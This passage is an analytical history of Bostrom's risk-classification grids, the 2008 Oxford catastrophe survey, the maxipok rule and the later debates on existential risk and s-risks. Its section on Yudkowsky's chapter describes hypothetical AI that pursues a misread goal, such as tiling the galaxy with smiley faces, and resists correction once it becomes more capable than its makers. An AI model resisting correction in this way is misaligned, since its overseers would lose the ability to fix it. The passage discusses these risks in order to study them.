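- the famines of British India and of China's Great Leap Forward
- the destruction of native American populations by smallpox and other diseases after Europeans arrived

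They add the Mongol conquests with a "probably" and the Belgian Congo with a "perhaps".

The list fits the numbers better than it fits the diagram. Ten million deaths in 2008 would have been about 0.15% of the people alive, a small part of humanity. Several of the events took place mainly within one country or region. The diagram's example of a local terminal risk is genocide, but the Nazi genocides are on the list of global catastrophes. Similarly, the Taiping Rebellion qualifies as a global catastrophe by its death toll but could be called local under the row headings.

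Whether a harm qualifies also depends on what counts as one event. Infectious diseases were killing about 15 million people a year when the book appeared, a quarter of all deaths. Together they passed the higher reference point of ten million deaths every year, but no single group did. The largest, upper respiratory infections, killed 3.9 million a year, and HIV/AIDS killed 2.9 million. At that rate, HIV/AIDS alone would have passed ten million over four years. Bostrom and Cirkovic acknowledge that the list depends on how one separates and classifies misfortunes and chronic conditions.

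Risks can enter or leave the category as circumstances or knowledge change. The editors judged that climate change posed no significant global catastrophic risk for several decades, but were concerned about what accumulating emissions might do later. Their definition, like Bostrom's in 2002, also covers risks that exist only because people are ignorant. Astronomers were then trying to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across by the end of 2008. If they found none on course for Earth, the risk would fall considerably, even though only people's knowledge had changed.

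### "Cosmic" and "hellish"

Existential risks are in the worst of the twelve cells, but Bostrom and Cirkovic thought that even worse risks were conceivable. They extended each axis with a label in brackets, placing "cosmic" above trans-generational scope and "hellish" to the right of terminal intensity.

A cosmic disaster would destroy the potential of our future light cone to produce intelligent or self-aware beings. The light cone is everything that a signal from Earth could ever reach at or below the speed of light. Human extinction alone would do much less damage, because another intelligent species might evolve on Earth and life might arise on other planets. The editors estimate that the Earth has about a billion years left in which such a species might evolve, although nothing guarantees that one would.

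The physicist Frank Wilczek's chapter on particle accelerators discusses two disasters that critics had feared. The first was that an accelerator might create a tiny black hole that swallowed the planet, which would be an existential catastrophe. The second was that it might tip empty space into a different state, and that the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. This would be a cosmic catastrophe as well as an existential one. Wilczek considers both exceedingly unlikely, partly because cosmic rays with far more energy have been striking the Earth and the Moon for billions of years without any such result.

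"Hellish" covers states worse than death or never existing. The editors' examples are permanent and extreme forms of slavery or mind control. In 2002, Bostrom had counted permanent enslavement as terminal and assumed that being alive is not worse than not existing. The new label allows for lives that are worse than not existing, a possibility that later writers on suffering risks explored in much more depth.

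With these labels added, the existential cell is no longer the extreme corner of the grid. Eternal enforced misery for every being within reach would be cosmic in scope and hellish in severity, and so worse than extinction on both axes. Bostrom and Cirkovic offer the extensions only as conceptual possibilities and do not use them to organise the book.

### How much worse is the top corner?

The editors say that many theories of value, though not all, allow for fates worse than death. Disputes about value also affect the main grid, because the weight given to possible future people determines how much worse an existential catastrophe is judged to be than other catastrophes.

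The grid ranks risks by scope and severity but does not specify how much worse one cell is than another. People can therefore accept the same grid whether they count only those who die or also everyone who might have lived later.

Bostrom and Cirkovic write in a footnote that, if future lives count fully, maximising expected value means in practice minimising existential risk under many theories that judge actions by the total value of their results, including total utilitarianism. They add that these theories face a problem called infinitarian paralysis. If the universe already contains an infinite amount of good and bad, no action seems to change the total, so the theories give no basis for choosing one action over another.

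The editors chose to cover the wider category rather than existential risks alone because they wanted a broader foundation for thinking about large risks. This choice also has a practical advantage, since anyone can see a reason to prevent another Spanish flu without settling the value of future people. The drawback is that the label "global catastrophic" covers both a flu pandemic and the end of humanity, and some readers will consider the difference between those two larger than any other in the diagram.

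### Artificial intelligence in the volume

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, wrote the book's chapter on AI, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006). He had a draft ready by August 2006, almost two years before publication. Bostrom and Cirkovic placed the chapter among those on risks from unintended consequences. Their introduction says that AI "is not an ongoing or imminent global catastrophic risk" and that its seriousness, unlike that of pandemics, is controversial. But they call general AI that surpasses the human brain one of the main challenges to humanity's future, arguably the main one, and add that a friendly superintelligence could remove many other dangers.

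Yudkowsky quotes a version of Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe but does not use the grid. The quotation shows that the definition influenced this early work on AI safety. He then divides failures to build a safe and beneficial AI, which he calls "Friendly AI", into two overlapping kinds.

In a philosophical failure, the makers build something that would help nobody even if it worked. Yudkowsky's example is a programmer who instructs a powerful machine to set up communism, or any other favourite political system, in the belief that it will make people happier. That prediction may be false. The programmer has fixed the means instead of the end, so the machine could not change its methods when it learned more, as it could if it had been told to pursue people's happiness.

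In a technical failure, the code doesn't do what its makers think it does. Yudkowsky tells a story about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each set. The network sorted the other half perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warns that the story may be apocryphal, but says that people who build neural networks have to guard against such failures.

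Yudkowsky applied the lesson to a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who suggested teaching machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then making human happiness the basic goal of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky pointed out that a network trained on smiling faces might also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. While the machine was weak, it could get the right response only by doing what people asked and making them smile. Once it was far more capable than its makers, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Testing the machine while it was weak would not reveal the problem, and once it was more capable it could resist correction.

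Hibbard replied that the comparison with the tank network does not hold for reinforcement learning in general, in which a system learns from rewards. He recommended a two-layer design in which people's expressions of agreement train the machine to recognise happiness, and that recognition then guides its actions. This would catch some errors while people were still judging the results. It is less clear that the design would meet Yudkowsky's main objection, about a machine powerful enough to affect the people doing the judging.

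Yudkowsky also thought a machine might become that powerful very quickly, because an AI that could rewrite its own code might get better at rewriting it. This would leave little opportunity to learn by trial and error. The editors conclude from his view that superintelligence might leave humanity "either completely safe or altogether doomed", whereas wars, plagues and earthquakes can cause disasters of many sizes.

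### The Oxford survey

A few weeks after the book came out, people at a conference on the same subject gave estimates that followed this pattern. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, held the conference from 17 to 20 July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report the results of an informal questionnaire that went round among the participants. It asked for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, at three levels of death toll. These were the median answers:

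| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
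| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes | not asked | not asked | 19% |

AI is the only cause for which the participants' median estimate is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction. Their median estimate for a natural pandemic killing a billion people was the same as for AI, but their estimate for one killing everyone was a hundred times lower. Each figure is the median of a separate set of answers, so the matching AI figures don't show that any one participant thought a disaster that killed a billion people would certainly kill everyone else. Still, the pattern resembles the all-or-nothing outcome that the editors had described.

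The overall figure of 19% became the survey's best-known result, but the evidence behind it is thin. Sandberg and Bostrom do not state how many people answered, although they plot the individual responses. They left out blank answers, which would have raised the medians if some blanks meant zero. They warn that vivid examples and splitting a danger into separate items can distort such guesses, and they advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than most. Bostrom later described the respondents in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* as mainly academic experts on various global catastrophic risks, whose views did not necessarily represent those of experts more widely.

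The participants also disagreed about what to do. Some advised governments not to fund technologies such as AI and nanotechnology. Others wanted crash programmes to ensure that the right people controlled these technologies and understood their dangers.

The three levels do not match the rows and columns of the grid. A million deaths falls in the range that Bostrom and Cirkovic had left vague, and all three levels measure only how many people die. The questionnaire therefore had no place for an existential catastrophe that left people alive, such as a permanent tyranny. When Sandberg and Bostrom invited participants to name risks missing from the list, several suggested a totalitarian world government.

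## The 2013 grid and the four classes of existential risk

The 2002 and 2008 grids ranked existential risks above all others but gave no figure for the gap. Bostrom supplied one in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in *Global Policy* in early 2013. The paper also contains a third version of the grid and a new division of its top corner into four classes. An earlier version of the paper had a bolder title, *Existential risk prevention as the most important task for humanity* (Bostrom, 2011).

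### Assumptions about value

A risk is a prospect that somebody judges to be bad, so nobody can say how serious it is without a standard to judge it by. One possible standard is the preferences of a particular person, which would suit an adviser working for that person. Bostrom wanted to know what society's priorities ought to be, so he chose an ethical standard. Moral philosophers disagree about which one is right, and he does not try to settle the matter. Before drawing the grid, he adopts a simplified version of one family of theories, with these assumptions:

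- A person's life usually has significant positive value.
- Value adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
- The value of a life of a given length and quality does not depend on when it takes place, or on whether the person already exists.

If lives usually had negative value, human extinction would be an improvement and would not belong on a diagram of risks. If value did not add up, harming a million people might be no worse than harming one person in the same way, and there would be little reason to measure scope.

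The assumption about timing matters most for the upper rows. An economist who discounts future lives by 1% a year counts a life a thousand years from now as about one 21,000th of a life today, so harm to distant generations would count for almost nothing. Someone who gives no weight to people who do not yet exist would consider a virus that painlessly made everyone infertile bad only for people already alive, many of whom want children.

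Bostrom says that the assumptions could be relaxed and that he is keeping to the simplest case.

### Fifteen cells

The new grid crosses five levels of scope with three of severity, the axis that the earlier grids called intensity:

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | Loss of one species of beetle | Dark age | X (existential risk) |
| Trans-generational | One original Picasso painting destroyed | Destruction of cultural heritage | Ephemeral global tyranny |
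| Global | Global warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Ageing |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Car is stolen | Fatal car crash |

The main change in the 2013 grid is an extra row. Bostrom and Cirkovic had used "trans-generational" for harm to every generation that could come to exist, and the row below it covered harm to a large part of the human population. A world tyranny that lasts 300 years and then collapses fits neither description well. In the 2013 grid, "trans-generational" moves down a row and means affecting humanity for numerous generations, which suits the tyranny. The new term "pan-generational" covers harm to all or almost all future generations.

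The words "almost all" also allow the top row to include human extinction 500 years from now, even though about twenty generations would have lived in the meantime.

Bostrom also replaced "terminal" with "crushing", without explaining why. The definitions are nearly identical, and both cover death and a permanent, drastic reduction in quality of life. But "terminal" suggests an ending, which makes it an awkward label for a tyranny whose subjects survive and whose distant descendants are free. A temporary regime can still ruin the whole life of each person born under it, so the severity axis can describe how badly people fare and leave the number of generations harmed to the scope axis.

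The dark age is harder to place in the top row because dark ages normally end. It fits there if it would leave every later generation somewhat worse off. A dark age that never ended would prevent humanity from developing advanced technology, so Bostrom's classification would move it one cell over, into the top-right corner.

The formal definition of existential risk also changed. The 2008 definition referred to quality of life, while the 2013 definition covers risks that threaten the "premature extinction" of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its "potential for desirable future development". The 2002 definition had included "potential" but not "premature" or "desirable". The word "desirable" makes the concept depend explicitly on a judgement about which futures are good.

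### What the grid can rank

Bostrom writes that, if probability is held constant, risks become more serious towards the upper right of the diagram. As with the earlier grids, this ranks one cell above another only if the first is at least as high on both axes and higher on at least one.

Counting the pairs that fail this test shows how much of the grid has no fixed order. Fifteen cells make 105 pairs. To find a pair that cannot be compared, pick two of the five rows, which can happen in ten ways, and two of the three columns, which can happen in three. The four cells where they cross form the corners of a rectangle. The upper-left corner has the broader scope and the lower-right corner the greater severity, so those two have no order, while every other pair of corners does. Each rectangle therefore contributes one pair, which gives 10 × 3 = 30. The same method works for the earlier grids:

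| Grid | Cells | Pairs of cells | Pairs with no fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 6 | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| 2008 | 12 | 66 | 18 (27%) |
| 2013 | 15 | 105 | 30 (29%) |

Each revision divided harms into more kinds but left a larger share of the pairs of cells unranked. The fatal car crash and the loss of a beetle species have the most unranked pairs, at eight of a possible fourteen each. The grid does not even rank a fatal crash as worse than the congestion caused by one extra vehicle, because the congestion affects more people.

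Genocide and the thinning of the ozone layer are another such pair. Genocide is more severe, but ozone loss affects more people. Suppose a genocide kills a million people who would each have lived another 40 years, for a loss of 40 million years of life, and thinner ozone takes the equivalent of two days of life from each of seven billion people, for a loss of about 38 million years. The genocide is then slightly worse. At three days each, the loss from thinner ozone rises to about 57 million years, which makes it worse than the genocide.

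This comparison assumes that value can be added up. Many people would refuse to weigh a genocide against any number of lost days, but they can still use the grid, because it does not rank the two cells.

The top corner outranks all fourteen other cells only when the probabilities are equal. A government might have to choose between removing a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction and preventing a genocide that is otherwise certain. To compare these options by expected value, it would need to know how many times worse extinction is than the genocide, which the grid does not specify.

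### From order to size

Bostrom begins his estimate with a graph of world population over the previous century. The two world wars, the Holocaust and the Spanish flu barely show on it. An existential catastrophe might show very clearly, but he agrees with Parfit that the main loss would be the future it prevented.

His most conservative estimate keeps everyone on Earth. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, there is room for 10¹⁸ years of human life. At about a hundred years each, that makes 10¹⁶ lives. Suppose that somebody reduces existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is:

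10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

A reduction in existential risk too small to measure would thus be worth as much as saving 100 million people. By the same arithmetic, saving a billion lives is worth no more than reducing existential risk by one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. Bostrom suggests that the side effects of such a rescue on existential risk, good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the rescue itself.

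He also gives much larger estimates. If people settle other planets, the part of the universe they can reach could support at least 10³⁴ years of human life. If future minds run on computers, he puts the figure at 10⁵⁴ years. Bostrom equates this last figure with 10⁷¹ computer operations and assumes that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, but those numbers give 10⁵⁴ seconds of experience, not years. He then converts the figure to 10⁵² lives, gives it a 1% chance of being correct, and considers cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. The product is 10³⁰ lives, but he reports the equivalent of 10²⁰. These errors make little difference to his case, because he could make it with the Earth-bound estimate alone.

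A more serious difficulty is that people saved from one catastrophe may soon meet another. The philosopher David Thorstad raises this problem of background risk in the podcast episode *Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk*. Bostrom's own notes cite the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year, or about 9.5% over a century. If that rate continued indefinitely, humanity would last another thousand years on average. A billion people at a time would then live ten billion lives in total instead of 10¹⁶, and the same tiny cut in risk would be worth 100 lives instead of 100 million. The larger figures therefore hold only if the risk eventually falls almost to zero and stays there.

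The calculation also makes very small probabilities important, and Bostrom warns that these are hard to trust. Suppose a scientific analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis contains a crucial mistake, and a 1% chance of disaster if it does, the overall chance is about one in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. The physicists who calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere had to consider how likely they were to have overlooked something.

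Bostrom reports that people who had examined the question typically put total existential risk for the 21st century at 10–20%, but he stresses that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement. Humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years but has no such record with new technologies, so he expects most of the danger to come from them.

### The maxipok rule

Bostrom uses this calculation to support the maxipok rule, which his 2002 paper proposed without a calculation of this kind. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", one without an existential catastrophe.

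Maxipok differs from the better-known maximin rule, which is to choose the action with the best worst case. Nobody can rule out extinction completely. For example, a change in the state of empty space might already be spreading towards Earth from a distant galaxy. The worst case of every action is therefore extinction, so following maximin would mean choosing whichever action is best if extinction is near. Bostrom says everyone should then start partying, a conclusion he finds tempting but implausible. Maxipok avoids this conclusion because it depends on how likely the worst case is.

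He again presents maxipok as a rule of thumb that leaves room for other moral aims, and he limits it to people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, which excludes parents looking after a sick child. He concedes in a footnote that adding up value raises unresolved problems when the values are infinite or the probabilities extremely small. This matters because his argument multiplies an enormous number by a tiny one.

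These cautions are in tension with other parts of the paper, such as its summary for policymakers, which states that a moral case can be made that reducing existential risk is "strictly more important than any other global public good". A commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* distinguishes the rule of thumb from a stronger principle and thinks Bostrom sometimes writes in support of the stronger one. The rule also treats all OK outcomes alike, however much better some are than others. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against relying on the rule for a related reason.

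Bostrom argues that people can reject his assumptions about value and still want to prevent existential catastrophes. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases ethics in this area on a commitment to the future of humanity as "a vast project" that includes the search for knowledge and the hope for a more just society. Bostrom also suggests that we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. He thinks most people alive today would probably support efforts to prevent existential catastrophes after careful deliberation, even if nobody counted the interests of future people.

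These views provide a reason to act, but without a multiplier of 10¹⁶ they do not establish that reducing existential risk should come before everything else. Bostrom acknowledges that its priority may vary substantially between moral theories. At one extreme, he cites the philosopher James Lenman, who argued that it largely does not matter when humanity dies out, as long as it is not too soon.

### Four ways to lose the future

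Most discussion of existential risk before 2013 was about extinction. Bostrom describes three other kinds of failure that he considers comparably serious. He defines all four in terms of technological maturity, the stage at which humanity can produce nearly as much, and control nature nearly as fully, as will ever be feasible. A mature civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build conscious artificial minds. It would need to be able to do these things easily, but it would not have to do them.

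| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | An engineered virus kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | A stable world government blocks new technology for good |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed | Machines without consciousness replace people |
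| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently | Hostile aliens destroy a flourishing civilisation |

The four classes correspond roughly to the bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers of 2002, with technological maturity replacing posthumanity in the definitions. A bang had to be fairly sudden, but the 2013 extinction class also includes slow extinction. Destructive competition between machine intelligences, which was classed as a whimper in 2002, can count as a flawed realisation in the 2013 grid.

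**Human extinction.** As in 2002, the definition covers all intelligent life from Earth, so evolving into another species would not count as extinction. Bostrom says that permanently preventing such a change might itself be an existential catastrophe.

A new intelligent species might also evolve after humans died out, though this would be less likely if the great apes died out too. Bostrom still counts human extinction as an existential catastrophe, because the new species might not have the qualities we have reason to value. This is hard to reconcile with his definition, since the new species would also be intelligent life from Earth.

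One form of **permanent stagnation** is unrecovered collapse, in which humanity loses much of its technology and never regains it. Bostrom expects survivors of even a complete collapse to rebuild eventually, so a convincing scenario needs a reason why they could not. They might lack some critical resource, or somebody might have discovered a way for tiny groups to bring down any civilisation.

In a plateau scenario, progress stops far below technological maturity, perhaps because a world government uses constant surveillance and brain-altering drugs to make its overthrow impossible.

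In a recurrent collapse, civilisation falls and recovers repeatedly. The cause would have to be strong enough to bring down civilisation every time but never strong enough to kill everyone, and no later civilisation could learn to avoid it. Longer series of cycles are also less likely. If each cycle had a 10% chance of ending in either extinction or escape to a higher level, the pattern would have about a one in 200 chance of lasting 50 cycles. Bostrom adds that if long series of collapses were common, it would be odd for us to find ourselves in the first cycle.

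The plateau brings back the 2002 paper's mismatch between grid and definition. Bostrom says that permanent stagnation, like extinction, involves "pan-generational crushing", but people in a civilization that has plateaued might live as well as we do. Bostrom and Cirkovic had handled such cases by comparing quality of life with what would otherwise have been possible, but the 2013 description of "crushing" does not mention that comparison.

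**Flawed realisation.** A civilisation in this class becomes technologically mature, but the outcome is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Dismally" means that humanity can achieve only a small part of the possible value, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix this later. In what Bostrom calls unconsummated realisation, humanity develops mature technology but fails to put it to good use. In his example, machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence, but its makers design the machines in a way that leaves them without conscious experience. The resulting civilisation might be rich and capable, but arguably nobody would be there to enjoy it. Less extreme versions have far fewer conscious minds than were possible, or minds much less happy than they could have been.

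In ephemeral realisation, humanity's situation is good at first but cannot last. For example, humanity might split into competing factions as it reaches maturity and miss its last chance to unite. The factions could then waste the resources of many star systems in a race to claim them.

Bostrom judges such futures by their long-run course, because a mature civilisation would start with little more than one planet and would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually obtain. A bad start would therefore matter little if people later corrected it. He calls a delay of several million years "brief", which suggests that the welfare of any one generation has little effect on his assessment.

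In **subsequent ruination**, unlike ephemeral realisation, the civilisation has a sound start and something goes wrong afterwards. Bostrom thinks the main danger might be intelligent adversaries from outside, such as aliens or, if we live in a computer simulation, its operators.

People today can do little about subsequent ruination except help humanity reach maturity safely. The class still matters for the estimate of 10¹⁶ lives, because that estimate assumes a long future after present dangers have passed. Bostrom suggests that the risk of subsequent ruination might be low, because a disaster on one planet could not destroy a civilisation with many self-sustaining colonies, few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and a superintelligent civilisation would be better at foreseeing trouble. If he is right, the background risk would fall once humanity had reached maturity safely.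 These arguments are conjecture about a civilisation unlike any that has existed.

### Descriptions and value judgements

Bostrom points out that extinction and stagnation are defined purely descriptively, while flawed realisation and subsequent ruination depend on value judgements. An observer could in principle establish that humanity had died out, or that its technology had stopped short of the feasible maximum, without judging whether this was bad. But deciding that a mature civilisation is "dismally" flawed, or that its prospects were good before it lost them, requires a view about what a good future contains.

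Two people might agree on every fact about the civilisation of unconscious machines, including that nobody there feels anything, and still disagree about its value. Someone who thinks that only conscious experience has value would consider that future an almost total loss, while someone who values scientific discovery for its own sake might consider it a partial success if the machines made great discoveries. Further study of the machines would not settle the disagreement.

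Bostrom compares existential risk to concepts such as democracy, which are also partly evaluative but have clear cases. People can agree that a black hole is not a democracy without a theory of politics. Similarly, he expects general agreement that humanity would fall far short of its potential if a small population lived miserably in a ruined ecosystem while great technological powers went unused.

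The first two classes have descriptive definitions but still involve some value judgements. Bostrom uses technological maturity as the dividing line because mature technology could produce things of great value, such as astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. A person who saw little value in more lives or greater control over nature could accept that a plateau meets the definition but deny that it is a disaster. Bostrom allows for this, saying that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition and that one might even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one.

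Bostrom also proposes a way to act while these disagreements remain. If we know what an event would do, and are sure the result would not be good but unsure whether it would be bad, we have a reason to avoid it. An outcome that might be existentially bad can therefore count as an existential risk even when its effects are certain. He imagines a completely reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they would risk choosing a future that looked ideal but turned out to be dismally flawed.

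Bostrom draws a further argument for preventing existential catastrophes from this uncertainty, one that relies less on the number of future lives. If we do not yet know which outcomes are best, we should make sure that wiser and more capable people can choose later, and an existential catastrophe would take that choice away. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-flight. Reducing thrust until the rocket hovers would save fuel and keep it in place for longer, but it would crash when the fuel ran out. Burning fuel faster would let it escape the Earth's gravity. He thinks humanity likewise needs to keep developing, but that the fastest route to technological maturity may not be the safest, because some technologies might be fatal if people acquire them before they have enough insight and coordination to handle them.

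## Disputes over the axes and the top category, 2015 to 2026

The lower three rows of Bostrom's 2013 grid sort harms by how many people they reach, and the upper two by how many generations they last. Since 2015, writers who accept this general way of ranking risks have disagreed about whether one axis can measure both, whether extinction is the worst outcome, and how much humanity would have to lose before the loss counted as existential.

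### Space and time

Torres pointed out in January 2015 that the scope axis of the 2008 grid mixes two measures, the number of people a harm affects at a given moment and the number it affects over time. "Personal", "local" and "global" describe the first, while "trans-generational" brings in time, yet the grid presents all four as alternatives. This implies that a harm to one person or one region can't last for generations.

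A harm can affect few people at a time and still last for generations. A mutation in someone's egg or sperm cells, for example, might cause an illness that people survive. It may affect only one person at any moment, but descendants can inherit it indefinitely. The 2008 grid can only put it in the same cell as a stolen car. Torres also compares the bombing of Hiroshima, which has affected several generations, with Superstorm Sandy, which struck New York in 2012 and did no such lasting harm. Torres counts both as local and endurable, so the grid puts them in the same cell.

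Two weeks later, Torres proposed three separate scales: space (personal, local or global), time (generational or transgenerational) and intensity (endurable or terminal). "Generational" means lasting for one or a few generations, and "transgenerational" means something close to permanent. The scales produce twelve categories, as many as the 2008 grid, but they sort some cases differently. Ageing is the only one of these cases that appears in Bostrom's diagrams, so the table places the others by his definitions:

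| Case | 2008 grid | 2013 grid | Separate scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing | Global, terminal (with a question mark) | Trans-generational, crushing | Global, generational, terminal |
| Loss of the Maldives to the sea | Local | Local | Local, transgenerational |
| Survivable inherited mutation | Personal, endurable | Personal, endurable | Personal, transgenerational, endurable |
| Global tyranny lasting 300 years | No clear place | Trans-generational, crushing | Global, endurable, between the two levels of time |
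| Global tyranny that never ends | Trans-generational, terminal | Pan-generational, crushing | Global, transgenerational, endurable |

The time scale handles ageing neatly. The population survives although each generation dies, so ageing is only generational in Torres's sense.

Both grids put the loss of the Maldives in the same row as a recession in one country, although a recession ends and the islands would not come back. The separate scales record that difference, which the grids leave out. They don't settle whether the loss is terminal, because that depends on whether the victim is the Maldivian state or its people. The state might cease to exist while most of the people moved elsewhere.

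The endless tyranny changes column because Torres uses "terminal" in its dictionary sense, so anything people survive counts as "endurable". Bostrom and Cirkovic had also counted a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life as terminal. Torres found this confusing and also redundant, since a harm to all future generations is already permanent. Under the stricter definition, however, only extinction falls in the grid's worst corner. Torres accepted that result in January but by February wanted to count the worst permanent tyrannies as existential risks again, because they could close off the future as completely as extinction and nobody could learn from either. Existential risk would then cover one category and the worst part of another, a less tidy definition than the single cell Torres meant to improve on.

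Torres also dropped the "imperceptible" column, on the grounds that a barely noticeable harm is just a mild endurable harm. The logic is fair, but the result is awkward because Torres counts every event of global scope as a global catastrophic risk, including ageing and the six-to-ten-year volcanic winter after the Toba eruption. Without a column for trivial harms, the 2008 grid's example of warming by a thousandth of a degree would also count.

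In a footnote, Torres sets aside the "pan-generational" row that Bostrom added in 2013. The addition answers part of the objection, because the row below can now hold a 300-year tyranny, for which Torres's time scale has no level. But the 2013 grid still gives a duration only to harms that affect humanity as a whole, so the objection stands for harms like the mutation and the Maldives.

A defender of the grid could reply that scope was always a count of people. Bostrom assumes that the value of a life does not depend on when it takes place, so a thousand victims spread over a thousand generations matter as much as a thousand in one village. If carriers of the mutation have two children on average and half of the children inherit it, there is about one carrier in each generation. After a thousand generations the mutation has harmed about a thousand people, so it could move up to the local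 row, and time would need no axis of its own. But the columns are about recovery, and when victims come one after another, there are centuries in which to find a cure.

The dispute matters least in the top corner, because a harm there has to be as broad as possible in both space and time.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

Bostrom and Cirkovic wrote the word "hellish" beyond the terminal column of their grid, but left it outside the diagram proper. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, made it a full column:

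| Scope | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Extinction | Global hellscape |
| Personal | Car is stolen | Death | Extended torture followed by death |

Sotala and Gloor reason that if a life can be worse than no life, a world can be worse than an empty one. They cite a survey in which most hospital patients with severe illnesses rated incontinence, reliance on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. The patients were judging conditions they might face, so Sotala and Gloor add that some people who live with such conditions have chosen euthanasia where it is legal.

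A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering in Earth's history. The scale comes from the number of minds that might one day exist. By one of Bostrom's estimates, a single star could support 10²⁵ of them. If one in a billion lived in hellish conditions, that would be 10¹⁶ minds, which equals his most conservative estimate of the number of future lives on Earth.

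A world like that could still be happy almost everywhere. Sotala and Gloor therefore distinguish three outcomes:

- In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population at some time suffers more than everyone in Earth's history put together.
- In a net suffering outcome, predominantly unhappy lives outnumber predominantly happy ones at some time.
- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones across everyone who will ever live.

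Suppose each happy life counts as +1, each unhappy one as −1, and never existing as 0. A century with four billion happy people and six billion unhappy ones scores −2 billion, which makes it a net suffering outcome. If the only later century has ten billion happy people and no unhappy ones, the total for both centuries is +8 billion, so this is not a pan-generational net suffering outcome.

Whether these outcomes are worse than extinction depends on a person's values. A classical utilitarian regards 10²⁰ happy lives as exactly as good as 10²⁰ miserable ones are bad. They might accept a century of net suffering if it led to greater happiness later, but would always prefer extinction to a pan-generational net suffering outcome. Other views give suffering more weight. Some people think making existing people happy matters more than creating happy people, so an empty future is no great loss.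 Others think no amount of happiness can make up for torture, or that happiness is only the absence of suffering, a view Sotala and Gloor find in Epicureanism and Buddhism. People with these views could prefer extinction even to a future in which most lives went well.

Daniel (2017), in the introductory talk *S-risks*, placed s-risks beyond extinction on both of Bostrom's axes, scope and severity. An s-risk could affect all sentient life in the universe, whereas extinction would affect all future human generations. It would also be more severe, because extinction would remove everything valuable but an s-risk would add a great deal that is bad in itself. In Daniel's example, from the television series *Black Mirror*, an uploaded copy of a woman's mind refuses to run her owner's house, so an operator speeds up time for her. She endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds.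 An s-risk would be like this for an enormous number of minds.

The operator in the story only wants obedience and is not a sadist. Daniel thinks deliberate cruelty accounts for a tiny part of the danger. People might create sentient machines that could not communicate, and never notice their suffering. Or a powerful AI might run simulations of sentient beings as a means to an unrelated goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls such side effects incidental s-risks, and distinguishes them from agential ones, which someone intends, and natural ones, which no one causes.

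Daniel presents s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, and there is a good case for this. A universe full of misery has lost its potential for desirable development, just as an empty one has, so the risk of one meets Bostrom's formal definition. It would also be strange to exclude s-risks from the top corner of a diagram when that corner is reserved for the worst outcomes and s-risks are worse than the others there.

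But some s-risks don't fit. In a passage revised in 2019, Daniel imagines a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. The suffering is astronomical, yet someone who thinks the happiness outweighs it could believe that humanity has achieved its full potential. Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, that person would have to call this universe an "OK outcome".

Other cases do not fit because the harm is temporary. In Greaves's example "Short-lived astronomical suffering", a powerful sadist creates more tortured people this century than are expected to live after 2200. The victims leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal. The harm could be as large as that of extinction, but humanity's later future is intact. Greaves considers the case unrealistic, and partly for that reason would be willing to exclude it by requiring an existential catastrophe to be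 permanent.

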